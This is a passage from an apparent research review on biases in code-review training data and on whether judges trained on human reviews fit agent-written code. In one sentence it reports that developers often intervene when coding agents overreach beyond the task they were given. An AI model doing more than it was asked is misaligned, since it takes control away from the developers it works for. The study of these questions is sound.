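Suppose 75% of the comments concern maintainability and the other 25% are functional comments, which report bugs. An update to the model lowers the loss on maintainability comments by 0.2 but raises the loss on functional comments by 0.4. The average loss changes by 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.05, so training favours the update even though it makes the model worse at reporting bugs. If each functional comment counted three times, both kinds would have equal weight, the average loss would rise by 0.1, and training would avoid the update.

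Many updates help with both kinds of comment, so the damage may be smaller in practice. Some kinds can still be too rare to learn well. Only 0.65% of the comments in the CodeReviewer data, about 1,150 across nine languages, concern logging (the messages a program records while it runs).

Test scores also average over easy and hard cases. In their 2024 audit, Tufano and colleagues found that two comment resolution models were good at simple formatting, such as adding spaces or parentheses, but struggled with complex bug fixes. They recommend removing the formatting cases from test sets because these cases inflate the exact match rate and an ordinary formatter can handle them. For comment generation, the comments that models reproduced successfully had a median length of six words, compared with 14 for those they got wrong.

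### Conventions, taste and formatting

Some style comments enforce a rule everyone on the project follows, some express one reviewer's preference, and some ask for layout changes that a formatter, a program that rewrites code in a standard layout, now makes automatically. The comments in the table are invented.

| Kind | Comment on `average_score` | How to recognize it in an archive | Treatment |
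|---|---|---|---|
| Binding convention | "Names of functions that can return None end in `_or_none` here." | Several reviewers ask for it, or a written guide requires it | Keep, with the project and date |
| Personal taste | "I'd call this `mean_score`." | One reviewer asks for it, and colleagues approve code without it | Give little weight |
| Formatting | "Please indent by four spaces." | The old and new versions become identical after formatting | Remove |

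A comment's wording often doesn't show whether it reflects a project convention or personal taste. In one of the 2024 audit's examples, a reviewer objected to a way of checking for empty text because the project used `String.isEmpty()` elsewhere. Someone who saw only the diff might take this for personal taste. Conventions also differ between projects. The company that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied strongly preferred self-explanatory names to comments in the code, so its reviewers might ask for a longer name where another team's would ask for an explanation.

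Reviewers' personal taste may matter less than authors suspect. In 973 ConQAT tasks, Beller and colleagues found that the choice of reviewer had no significant effect on how many edits a change went through. But ConQAT had only five active reviewers, and they could have asked for different edits in similar numbers.

Comments about formatting are the easiest kind to remove. A formatter could fix all but one type of the layout problems that Mäntylä and Lassenius recorded, the exception being missing blank lines between logical groups of code. ConQAT's developers already used a formatter, and few of their review edits concerned layout. If a team adopted a formatter only after years of reviews, its archive will still contain years of formatting comments that are no longer needed.

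One reason to keep the other maintainability comments is that less maintainable code takes longer to change. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues with two systems that did the same job. Adding features took 28% longer in the less maintainable system, and fixing errors took 36% longer. Tests that run the code don't detect such problems, and local conventions are often written down only in reviews.

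These comments also cover what current AI reviewers tend to omit. Lin and colleagues classed 75.9% of CodeRabbit's comments as functional (a share that includes false alarms) and 24.1% as being about maintainability, roughly the reverse of the human mix. Zhang and colleagues found that the four tools they tested raised design, documentation and maintainability much less often than human reviewers did. The tools passed only 7.9% to 27.0% of the tests made from human comments about maintainability. A current model may therefore learn more from old reviews about maintainability than about bugs.

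These comments may deserve less weight because programmers value them less. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) describes a survey by Turzo and Bosu in which practitioners ranked comments on functional defects, validation, logic, interfaces and the solution approach as the most useful, and those on documentation, code organization and layout lower. If a reviewing tool posts many comments about names, code authors may also skip its warning about a crash.

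"Solution approach" comments suggest a better way to solve the problem, and Mäntylä and Lassenius count them as maintainability comments. Giving less weight to every non-functional comment would therefore also suppress one of the types that programmers find most useful. It makes more sense to remove comments about formatting, give little weight to those about personal taste, and keep those about structure and shared conventions.

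### Cases that never reach the dataset

Keeping only the reviews that led to an edit or a merge introduces survivorship bias into the data. Other cases are missing because nobody wrote them down in the first place.

Many projects have no complete review record. Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 established open-source projects that claimed to review their code and found that only two reviewed every change. Many well-known projects mostly reviewed code by new developers, and several had review tools with empty databases. Researchers then narrow the selection further. The CodeReviewer data includes only large, busy projects, so it is unlikely to reflect the habits of a three-person team with a small codebase.

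Reviewers also give advice in meetings, in chats and at each other's desks. The company in the 2009 study kept no detailed records of what its reviewers found, and code authors made their fixes from handwritten notes. Mäntylä had to attend the meetings and record them. Without the study, most of those findings would have survived only in the code. ConQAT's rules required reviewers to write down even spoken suggestions, but few teams are likely to be that strict.

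Abandoned changes are easier to find, but researchers often exclude them, as Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues did in 2022. The remaining data would contain few submissions that were beyond repair. A reward model trained on it might learn to distinguish good code from slightly better code but not to recognize a design that reviewers would reject outright.

A dataset loses disputed comments if it keeps only those that led to an edit or, as with Google's filter, a reply of "Done." For example, a reviewer might ask for an empty-list check in `average_score`, then agree to leave the function unchanged after the author shows that the calling code already guarantees at least one score. A comment resolution model trained without such cases learns to edit the code in response to every request.

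### Silence as approval

Problems that nobody noticed are the hardest to recover. If a dataset treats uncommented code as correct, as CodeReviewer's does for change quality, it includes code with these problems as examples of good code.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 diff hunks are defective, and reviewers comment on 180 of those and on 70 of the 700 sound ones.

| | Commented | Not commented | Total |
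|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Sound | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Treating silence as approval mislabels 120 of the 750 uncommented hunks (16%). Treating every comment as a sign of a defect mislabels 70 of the 250 commented hunks. To balance the dataset, researchers might keep all the commented hunks and a random sample of 250 uncommented ones. About 40 of the uncommented hunks in this sample would be defective, so the balanced set of 500 would have about 110 wrong labels (22%).

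The labels also distort test scores. A perfect model would flag exactly the 300 defective hunks and score only 78% on the balanced set. A model could score higher by learning which defect-free hunks reviewers tend to comment on. CodeReviewer's accuracy of 73.9% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of its test labels are wrong.

If reviewers missed defects at random, the harm to training would be limited. Defective hunks would still draw comments more often than sound ones (60% compared with 10%), so a model that predicted comments would usually rank them as more suspicious. But if reviewers noticed only 5% of timing faults in parallel code and commented on 20% of long, sound hunks, the model would rate the long, sound hunks as riskier. Something like this probably happens in practice, because Heumüller and Ortmeier could predict CodeReviewer's labels fairly well from features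 such as length.

Many pull requests receive little or no comment. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies of open pull requests and shallow reviewing in which 64.7% of pull requests had no comments and 18% had only a remark such as "LGTM". Some of that code was surely fine, but in other cases perhaps nobody looked at it. A developer of Tycho, part of the Eclipse project, told Beller and colleagues that programmers there typically posted a change, waited three days and then merged it. They had to give others a chance to review the change, but they didn't need to get a review.

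*AACR-Bench* gives some idea of how much reviewers leave unsaid. The researchers took 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects and extracted 391 issues from the reviewers' comments. They then had six language models review the same code and 80 software engineers check the results, with at least two judging each comment. The engineers confirmed another 1,114 issues, so the original reviewers' comments accounted for only 26% of the total.

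That percentage doesn't apply to reviews in general. The benchmark includes only pull requests with at least three comments on particular lines, including one that led to an edit, so it excludes reviews without comments. The researchers used only the most-commented version of each pull request, and reviewers may have raised some of the "new" issues on other versions. A correct comment may also be too trivial for a busy reviewer to write. On the other hand, the total leaves out every problem that both the reviewers and the models missed.

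### Ways to correct the record

The easiest remedy is to keep rejected comments and abandoned changes where the archive still has them. Turzo and colleagues downloaded 795,226 merged and abandoned reviews from one open-source community's Gerrit server. Labelling the comments is difficult, however. Their scheme counts a comment as a false alarm if the change's author calls it invalid, or if no edit follows and the author doesn't agree to make one later. It would therefore mislabel a good comment that the author forgot to act on.

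It would be safer to use separate labels for requests the reviewer withdrew, requests the author refused and requests nobody answered. For comment resolution, the withdrawn requests can become examples where the right output is no edit. Similarly, abandoned changes should count as evidence against the code only if they have a stated objection.

Later bug fixes can expose faults that reviewers missed. A program can use the version history to trace the lines a fix changed back to the change that introduced them, then look up that change's review. If the hunk that introduced the lines drew no comment, its label becomes "defective". In the invented dataset, finding 50 of the 120 missed defects this way would leave 70 among the remaining 700 hunks, and the error rate would fall from 16% to 10%.

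The method can fail even on a simple fix like the one to `average_score`, which adds two lines without changing any old ones. The program then has no changed line to trace unless it also checks neighbouring lines. Some fixes respond to new requirements, and the original code was right when the reviewer approved it. Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) have the same problem, since a team may undo good code when another system isn't ready for it. Recent code has also had less time to fail, and a badly organized module may never produce a bug report.

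Defects found later are useful evidence because they don't depend on what the reviewer chose to mention. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* cites a finding by Thongtanunam and colleagues that reviews of defective files often discuss maintainability rather than functional problems. So code that drew comments about names can also contain a bug that no comment mentions.

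Change history can also supply examples of rare comments. Tufano and colleagues suggest, for instance, finding commits that add a missing log message and pairing the earlier code with a standard comment requesting one. No reviewer needs to have raised the point, but the training data must also include code that needs no log message, or the model will produce the comment everywhere.

Weighting comments by type can correct the mix but can't supply the missing cases. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest balancing datasets by type, but they didn't test this with the models they trained. Balancing also depends on accurate type labels. Turzo and colleagues' classifier chose the correct category out of five only 59.3% of the time. The language model that labelled the CodeReviewer data agreed closely with human annotators on type (kappa 0.88), but the check covered only 100 comments, of which only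 about 19 concerned bugs if the sample was typical.

Classification errors matter more when the type of comment being selected is rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are functional, and a classifier finds 160 of them but also wrongly selects 80 of the other 800. A third of the comments given extra weight would then not be functional. Unclear comments also make classification harder. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments* that 28.8% of the open-source comments they sampled lacked clarity in some respect.

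Relabeling a random sample is the most reliable remedy, because it can show how wrong the existing labels are. In a large archive with the same error rates as the invented dataset, engineers who read 100 random uncommented hunks would expect to find 16 defective ones. If they did, the true rate would plausibly be between about 10% and 24%. Reading 400 would narrow that range to about 13% to 20%.

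Such a sample is too small to train a large model but big enough to correct a test score. It can also improve the training labels. Researchers could give an uncommented hunk a 16% probability of being defective instead of labelling it as certainly correct. If the sample is large enough, they could use separate estimates for short and long hunks.

The engineers labelling the sample should include people who know the project. Outsiders can recognize a crash on an empty list, but they may not know that the team already has a function for calculating averages. Showing the engineers a model's suggestions, as *AACR-Bench* did, helps them find more problems but may draw their attention away from problems the model missed. Having them read at least part of the sample without suggestions would show how often that happens.

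## Whether past review norms fit agent-written code

Researchers have trained models mostly on reviews of code that people wrote, but a model trained on those reviews today will often have to score code written by AI agents. The question is whether such a model (a "judge") would rank agent-written changes in the same order as a project's current maintainers.

Ranking versions of code correctly is easier than scoring them accurately. Suppose an agent writes three versions of `average_score`, and the maintainers rank the one that returns None first and the one that crashes last. A judge that scores the versions 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the maintainers' order is useful for choosing among the agent's attempts, even if all its scores are low because agent code is unfamiliar to it. But it would be a poor guide to whether an agent's version is better than a colleague's.

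Nobody appears to have directly tested whether past review norms fit agent-written code. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) came close in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*. They predicted whether a pull request would merge from information available when it was opened, such as its size and description, and their best models had F1 scores above 0.95. But they trained and tested each model on the same kind of pull request (human, agent or mixed), and didn't test a model trained on human pull requests on agent ones. The scores are also less impressive than they look, since predicting a merge every time would score 0.89 if 80% of pull requests merged.

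### Merge rates and trust in the author

Most comparisons of agents and people use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests on GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev identifies agents by their bot accounts, labels and commit metadata. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of these, so averages over the subset mostly describe Codex. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) dates the subset from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents are old by current standards.

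Agents' merge rates vary widely. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports rates of 83.8% for pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% for human ones from the same authors and projects.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agent and human pull requests in the same projects and finds a much larger gap. The table applies the paper's percentages to 1,000 pull requests of each kind.

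| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone other than the author | 350 | 530 |
| Merged after that approval | 333 | 509 |
| Merged without it | 78 | 287 |
| All merged | 411 | 796 |

Pull requests that a third party had approved merged at about the same rate whether agents (95%) or people (96%) wrote them. More than half of the overall gap in merge rates comes from pull requests that no third party approved. Almost a third of all human merges are pull requests that people wrote and merged themselves without such approval. A judge trained on human merges would treat these as approved code, although perhaps only the author had looked at them.

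Trust probably explains some of the difference in approvals too. *Merged, Not Measured* finds that acceptance depends more on the project and the type of account than on the properties the researchers recorded for each fix. When an agent submits code through its own bot account, acceptance rises with the agent's track record in that project. The gap in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* may be small because the same people submitted both the agent-written and human-written code, so maintainers already knew them.

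*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) finds that the submitter's attributes are the strongest predictors of merging for both human and agent pull requests. However, more review activity was associated with a higher chance of merging for human pull requests and a lower chance for agent ones. A judge that had learned from human reviews to treat more review activity as a good sign would therefore be wrong about agent pull requests.

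That reversal may not hold for each agent separately. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) finds that Copilot's pull requests merged more often when people intervened. If Codex's pull requests drew less discussion than Copilot's, pooling the two could make discussion look harmful even if it helped both. The two studies may also define human involvement differently.

Using merges as labels is also a problem because a rejected fix may still be good code, for example when it is no longer relevant. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 46% of 3,225 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude in AIDev were closed without merging. It examines 306 of the rejected fixes and identifies 14 reasons for rejection, which *VeeReview* (2026) summarizes as problems with relevance, implementation, technology and the agent's provider.

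*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites two studies of rejected agent pull requests. In one, most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or their builds or tests failed. In the other, maintainers closed most of the rejected pull requests without commenting on the code. A judge would learn very little from rejections like these about what maintainers want.

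### Verdicts on unsigned code

METR's study of patches that pass their tests avoids much of this problem because METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. Two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest (all Python projects) reviewed the patches, which came from five models and covered 95 issues. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognized some AI-written code by its style.

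The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR treats this as a measure of noise and scales the agents' results so that 68% counts as 100%. On that scale, the share of agent patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

Some of the 32% may reflect changed standards as well as noise. A patch that was fine in 2019 might break a convention the project adopted later. The maintainers also had no automated checks to rely on. Still, the result is a reason for caution about historical labels in general, because about a third of these "approved" examples would have failed a second review.

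Disagreement between reviewers limits how well any judge can do. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), human raters agreed unanimously on only 81 of 115 patches before discussing them. In nine cases they disagreed about whether to accept changes beyond the problem the patch was meant to fix.

This disagreement matters more for agents, which often do more than they were told. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers cited such overreach as a reason for stepping in while an agent worked. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. A judge that is given only the code can't detect a misunderstood task, so it also needs the original request.

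The maintainers in METR's study raised objections that look familiar from reviews of human-written code, including verbose code, code that ignored the project's standards, and fixes that broke something else. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 did much worse on quality than Anthropic's models. Past review comments could plausibly help a judge recognize the problems the maintainers raised.

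These patches would make a good test of whether past review norms transfer to agent-written code. Researchers could train a judge on the three projects' old reviews and have it rank the patches for each issue. With about three patches per issue, there should be many cases where the maintainers accepted one and rejected another. The main obstacles are the small number of maintainers and the age of the models.

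### Different mistakes

Agent-written code could fail in ways that past reviewers rarely saw. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) finds that AI-generated code is often more compact and regular than human code, and warns that quality checks calibrated on human code may miss its recurring faults or overvalue its compactness. A judge that learned to associate tidy code with careful authors would have the same weakness.

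For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 about how code review had changed. The developers worked at a large software company, evidently Microsoft, where most of the researchers work. The table shows the share of respondents who said they encountered each problem more or less often than before AI-assisted programming. The rest saw no change.

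| Problem in review | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The code duplicated existing functions | 39% | 26% |
| The code broke conventions of style or architecture | 33% | 34% |
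| The author's edits didn't address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The same kinds of mistake kept appearing | 24% | 32% |

Only 242 to 317 people answered each of these questions, and they had to remember what reviews were like a few years ago. The response rate was about 9%, so people with strong views may be over-represented. The increase in duplicated functions was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and broken conventions did not change significantly.

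The survey moderately supports the idea that mistakes have changed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix. People make mistakes like this too, but a reviewer may be less suspicious when the code is neat and passes its tests.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested how well language models judge whether a coding agent's patches are correct. The patches came from 35 versions of the agent working on 250 GitHub issues, and tests determined which were correct. More capable versions wrote fewer bad patches, but the judges accepted a larger share of the bad ones. The same pattern appeared in eight versions of another agent, where the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match).

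Suppose a judge accepts 20 of an old agent's 100 bad patches and 20 of a new agent's 50. The new agent is better, but the judge now wrongly accepts 40% of bad patches instead of 20%. Correcting the judge's scores with the old error rate would therefore overestimate the new agent. When Li made this kind of correction with real data, the average error in comparing two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

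These were general language models rather than judges trained on reviews, and the standard was passing tests rather than maintainers' approval. Still, going from human code to agent code is a much bigger change than going from one version of an agent to another, so it would be unwise to assume that the error rates of a judge calibrated on human code stay the same. It is safer to check the judge against new human verdicts each time the agent changes. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* argues more broadly that no fixed reward stays effective as a coding model improves.

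### Authors who can't explain, and comments meant to teach

Reviewers use what they know about the author to decide how closely to read. One interviewee in Newman et al.'s study used to be less rigorous with colleagues whose code typically worked, but now reads every change "as if an intern has written the code". A trusted colleague's code may therefore have few comments in older records because the reviewer skimmed it. If an agent writes similar code today, a judge trained on those records might approve it, even though the same reviewer would now question it.

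Reviewers could also accept unusual code more easily when they could ask the author about it. A reviewer who wondered why `average_score` returned None could ask, learn that another team depended on it, and approve the change. If the author only passed on what an agent wrote, there may be nobody who knows the reason. The survey suggests this is now a common problem. A judge should probably be stricter about unexplained choices in agent code than old reviews suggest, or at least receive the agent's account of what it did and why.

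Comments meant to teach need different treatment. An experienced reviewer might show a new colleague a neater way to write a loop but still be willing to merge the original. A judge that counts every comment against the code would penalize that loop for something that didn't affect the merge. In the survey, 62% of respondents agreed that their exchanges with authors now felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

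Reviewers may thus stop making some of these remarks when an agent is the author, but some of the old ones are still useful. For example, telling a newcomer that the team keeps date functions in a shared module teaches them something, but it also states a requirement for the next author. As with personal taste, researchers can separate requirements from remarks that only teach by checking whether reviewers merged code that ignored the advice.

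Interviewees complained that agents repeat mistakes because feedback on one pull request doesn't reach the next, but survey respondents said repeated mistakes had become less common. Most interviewees had very heavy review loads, so they may have seen more of the worst cases. Either way, the complaint is a good reason to make old review comments available to agents.

### Larger changes and hurried reviews

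*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that significant lines per diff landed by people rose by 105.9% in a year, while diffs per developer rose by 51%. If the two averages cover the same work, each developer now submits about three times as many lines a month. The paper attributes over 80% of the growth in diffs to agentic AI. Over the same period, the share of diffs that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell.

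Large changes are a problem for a judge trained on small ones. CodeReviewer's training examples are single hunks. A judge could approve all 30 hunks of an agent's pull request and miss that together they duplicate an existing module. Maintainers also react to size itself, and in studies cited by Farrag, larger agent changes are less likely to be merged.

Pressure to review quickly also affects the quality of new review records. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents felt more of this pressure than before and 13% felt less. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

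Public projects show signs of the same thing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human review comments per thousand changed lines in open-source AI research projects. The rate fell for every type of pull request, including those with no detected AI use. Among pull requests by "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, only 3–7% had any human comments on particular lines. The rate may have fallen partly because the added code was routine, but the fall in pull requests with no detected AI use suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

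Hurried reviews make silence a worse label. Take the invented dataset of 1,000 hunks, 300 of them defective, and suppose reviewers have half as much time and make half as many comments of each kind:

| | Commented | Not commented | Defective among uncommented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal review | 250 | 750 | 120 (16%) |
| Hurried review | 125 | 875 | 210 (24%) |

The comments are as reliable as before, since 72% of them still concern defective code, but the uncommented code is worse. A team that wants recent data about agents could keep the comments but be suspicious of approvals without comments, especially when someone approved a large change within minutes.

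Some new approvals come from automated systems. Meta built one, RADAR, to reduce its reviewers' workload, and it can land some changes without any human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that RADAR had landed more than 331,000 diffs, and that diffs it reviewed were reverted a third as often as others. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, so the lower revert rate doesn't show that it judges code as well as people do. If researchers counted its approvals as human ones, a model trained on them to judge code would partly learn to agree with RADAR rather than with human reviewers.

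Some review comments posted under a person's name may also be AI-generated. Among respondents who described how they use AI for review, 46% generate comments and choose which to post, and 23% have them posted automatically without edits. AI-generated comments could change the mix of review topics, because *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) finds that security accounts for 19.1% of human reviews but 2.0% of AI-generated ones.

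The advantage of older records is that people wrote nearly all of the comments, whereas newer records cover agents' code. A sensible compromise would be to train on the older comments and pay maintainers to carefully review a modest sample of current agent changes, mainly for testing.

### Changing standards

A judge trained on old reviews also applies maintainers' past priorities, which may have changed. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was because AI tools now catch many small problems and reviewers no longer have time for them. Old comments about spacing or minor naming choices may therefore matter even less now.

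Projects are also adopting rules about the use of AI. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes contributing guides that cover permission to use AI, disclosure and human involvement. A good patch can break these rules, which would not appear in reviews from 2018. Policies on human review already differ sharply. The company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code, while the Debian project requires human review of every pull request.

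Some of this drift is easy to handle. A team can date each comment and give old ones less weight, or drop those that conflict with a newer written rule. It is harder to tell when reviewers have stopped caring about something, because the only sign is that they no longer comment on it, and hurried reviewers comment less on everything. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift substantially as agents write and review more code.

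### Rules that apply to every author

The best argument for applying past review norms to agent-written code is that past reviews record many reasons for rejecting code that don't depend on who wrote it. If a payment function expects amounts in cents, passing it euros is wrong whether a person or an agent does it. The same is true of reading the database directly from interface code when the project forbids it, or writing a function to calculate averages when the project already has one.

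Farrag offers some evidence that reviewers still rely on this kind of knowledge. Of 92,042 human comments on agent pull requests, 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change under review. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic matching misses many references. In one comment, a reviewer pointed out that `async_evaluate_dataframe` was the more common choice for a job the agent was documenting.

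For agent pull requests, the odds of a reviewer referring to existing code rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 15% to 59%). Human pull requests in mostly the same projects showed a similar pattern. Agents received slightly more of these references, but the difference was within the range the study had defined in advance as negligible. So reviewers seem to direct agents and people to existing code about equally often. The study didn't check whether reviewers ask both groups for the same things, and many of the "agent" pull requests came from developers' own accounts, which may make the two groups more alike.

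Newman and colleagues found that broken conventions became neither more nor less common, which supports the same conclusion. If agents ignored local rules much more than people do, reviewers would probably have noticed. However, several interviewees said that AI struggles in very large codebases and in old ones that mix outdated and new patterns. An agent that copies what it finds can easily choose the outdated pattern, but it could learn from old reviews which pattern the team was trying to get rid of.

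### Learning conventions from past commits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, tested whether an agent can learn a project's conventions from its history. They used the codebase of an internal system that trains AI models by reinforcement learning, where experts had reviewed and approved every commit. They selected 386 substantial commits out of 2,738, and from these took 24 for learning and seven later ones for testing.

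For each learning commit, the agent receives a task description and the code from before the change. It writes its own solution, then compares it with the human expert's and updates a document of notes on matters such as naming, shared functions and module boundaries. For each new task, the agent receives the finished notes along with the code.

If `average_score` were a learning commit, the agent might write the version that crashes, see that the expert's version checks for an empty list, and note that functions in this project return None when they have no data. The agent learns from its own mistakes, which partly addresses the worry that agents and people make different mistakes.

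The team compared Claude Opus 4.6 with and without the notes. The agent learned from commits one at a time or several in parallel, drawn either from all topics or only from the test task's topic. File overlap is the number of files that both the agent and the expert changed, divided by the number that either changed. Extra lines are relative to the length of the expert's solution.

| How the agent learned | File overlap, with notes | File overlap, without | Extra lines, with notes | Extra lines, without |
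|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, all topics | 80% | 61% | 69% | 159% |
| In parallel, same topic | 80% | 68% | 62% | 88% |
| In parallel, all topics | 81% | 72% | 80% | 106% |
| One at a time, same topic | 71% | 71% | 122% | 113% |

On average, the notes raised file overlap by about ten percentage points and made the solutions shorter. This is encouraging, but there were only seven tasks. The agent without notes was the same in every row, yet its overlap varied from 61% to 72%, so chance alone can change the result by about as much as the average gain. In one task, the agent with notes found the right file while the agent without notes edited the wrong one, and a single task like that adds 14 points to a seven-task average.

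Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also compared the solutions. In the condition with the most detailed results (in parallel, same topic), they rated solutions written with notes better than those without on logic, by 50% to 25%, and on avoiding redundant code, by 54% to 41%. They rated the solutions without notes better on code style, by 38% to 27%. The style result is surprising for a method meant to teach local conventions, but with so few tasks it could easily be chance. No maintainer judged the solutions, and one of the two models had also written them.

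The method learns from commits rather than review comments. Comments may have shaped the approved code, but the agent is given only the result and has to infer why it differs from its own attempt. In the example, returning None might be a rule for the whole project or one author's choice for one function, and the reviewer's comment could help show which. Li, Xu and colleagues could test this by showing the agent the review thread together with the expert's code, then asking maintainers which of the resulting patches they would merge.
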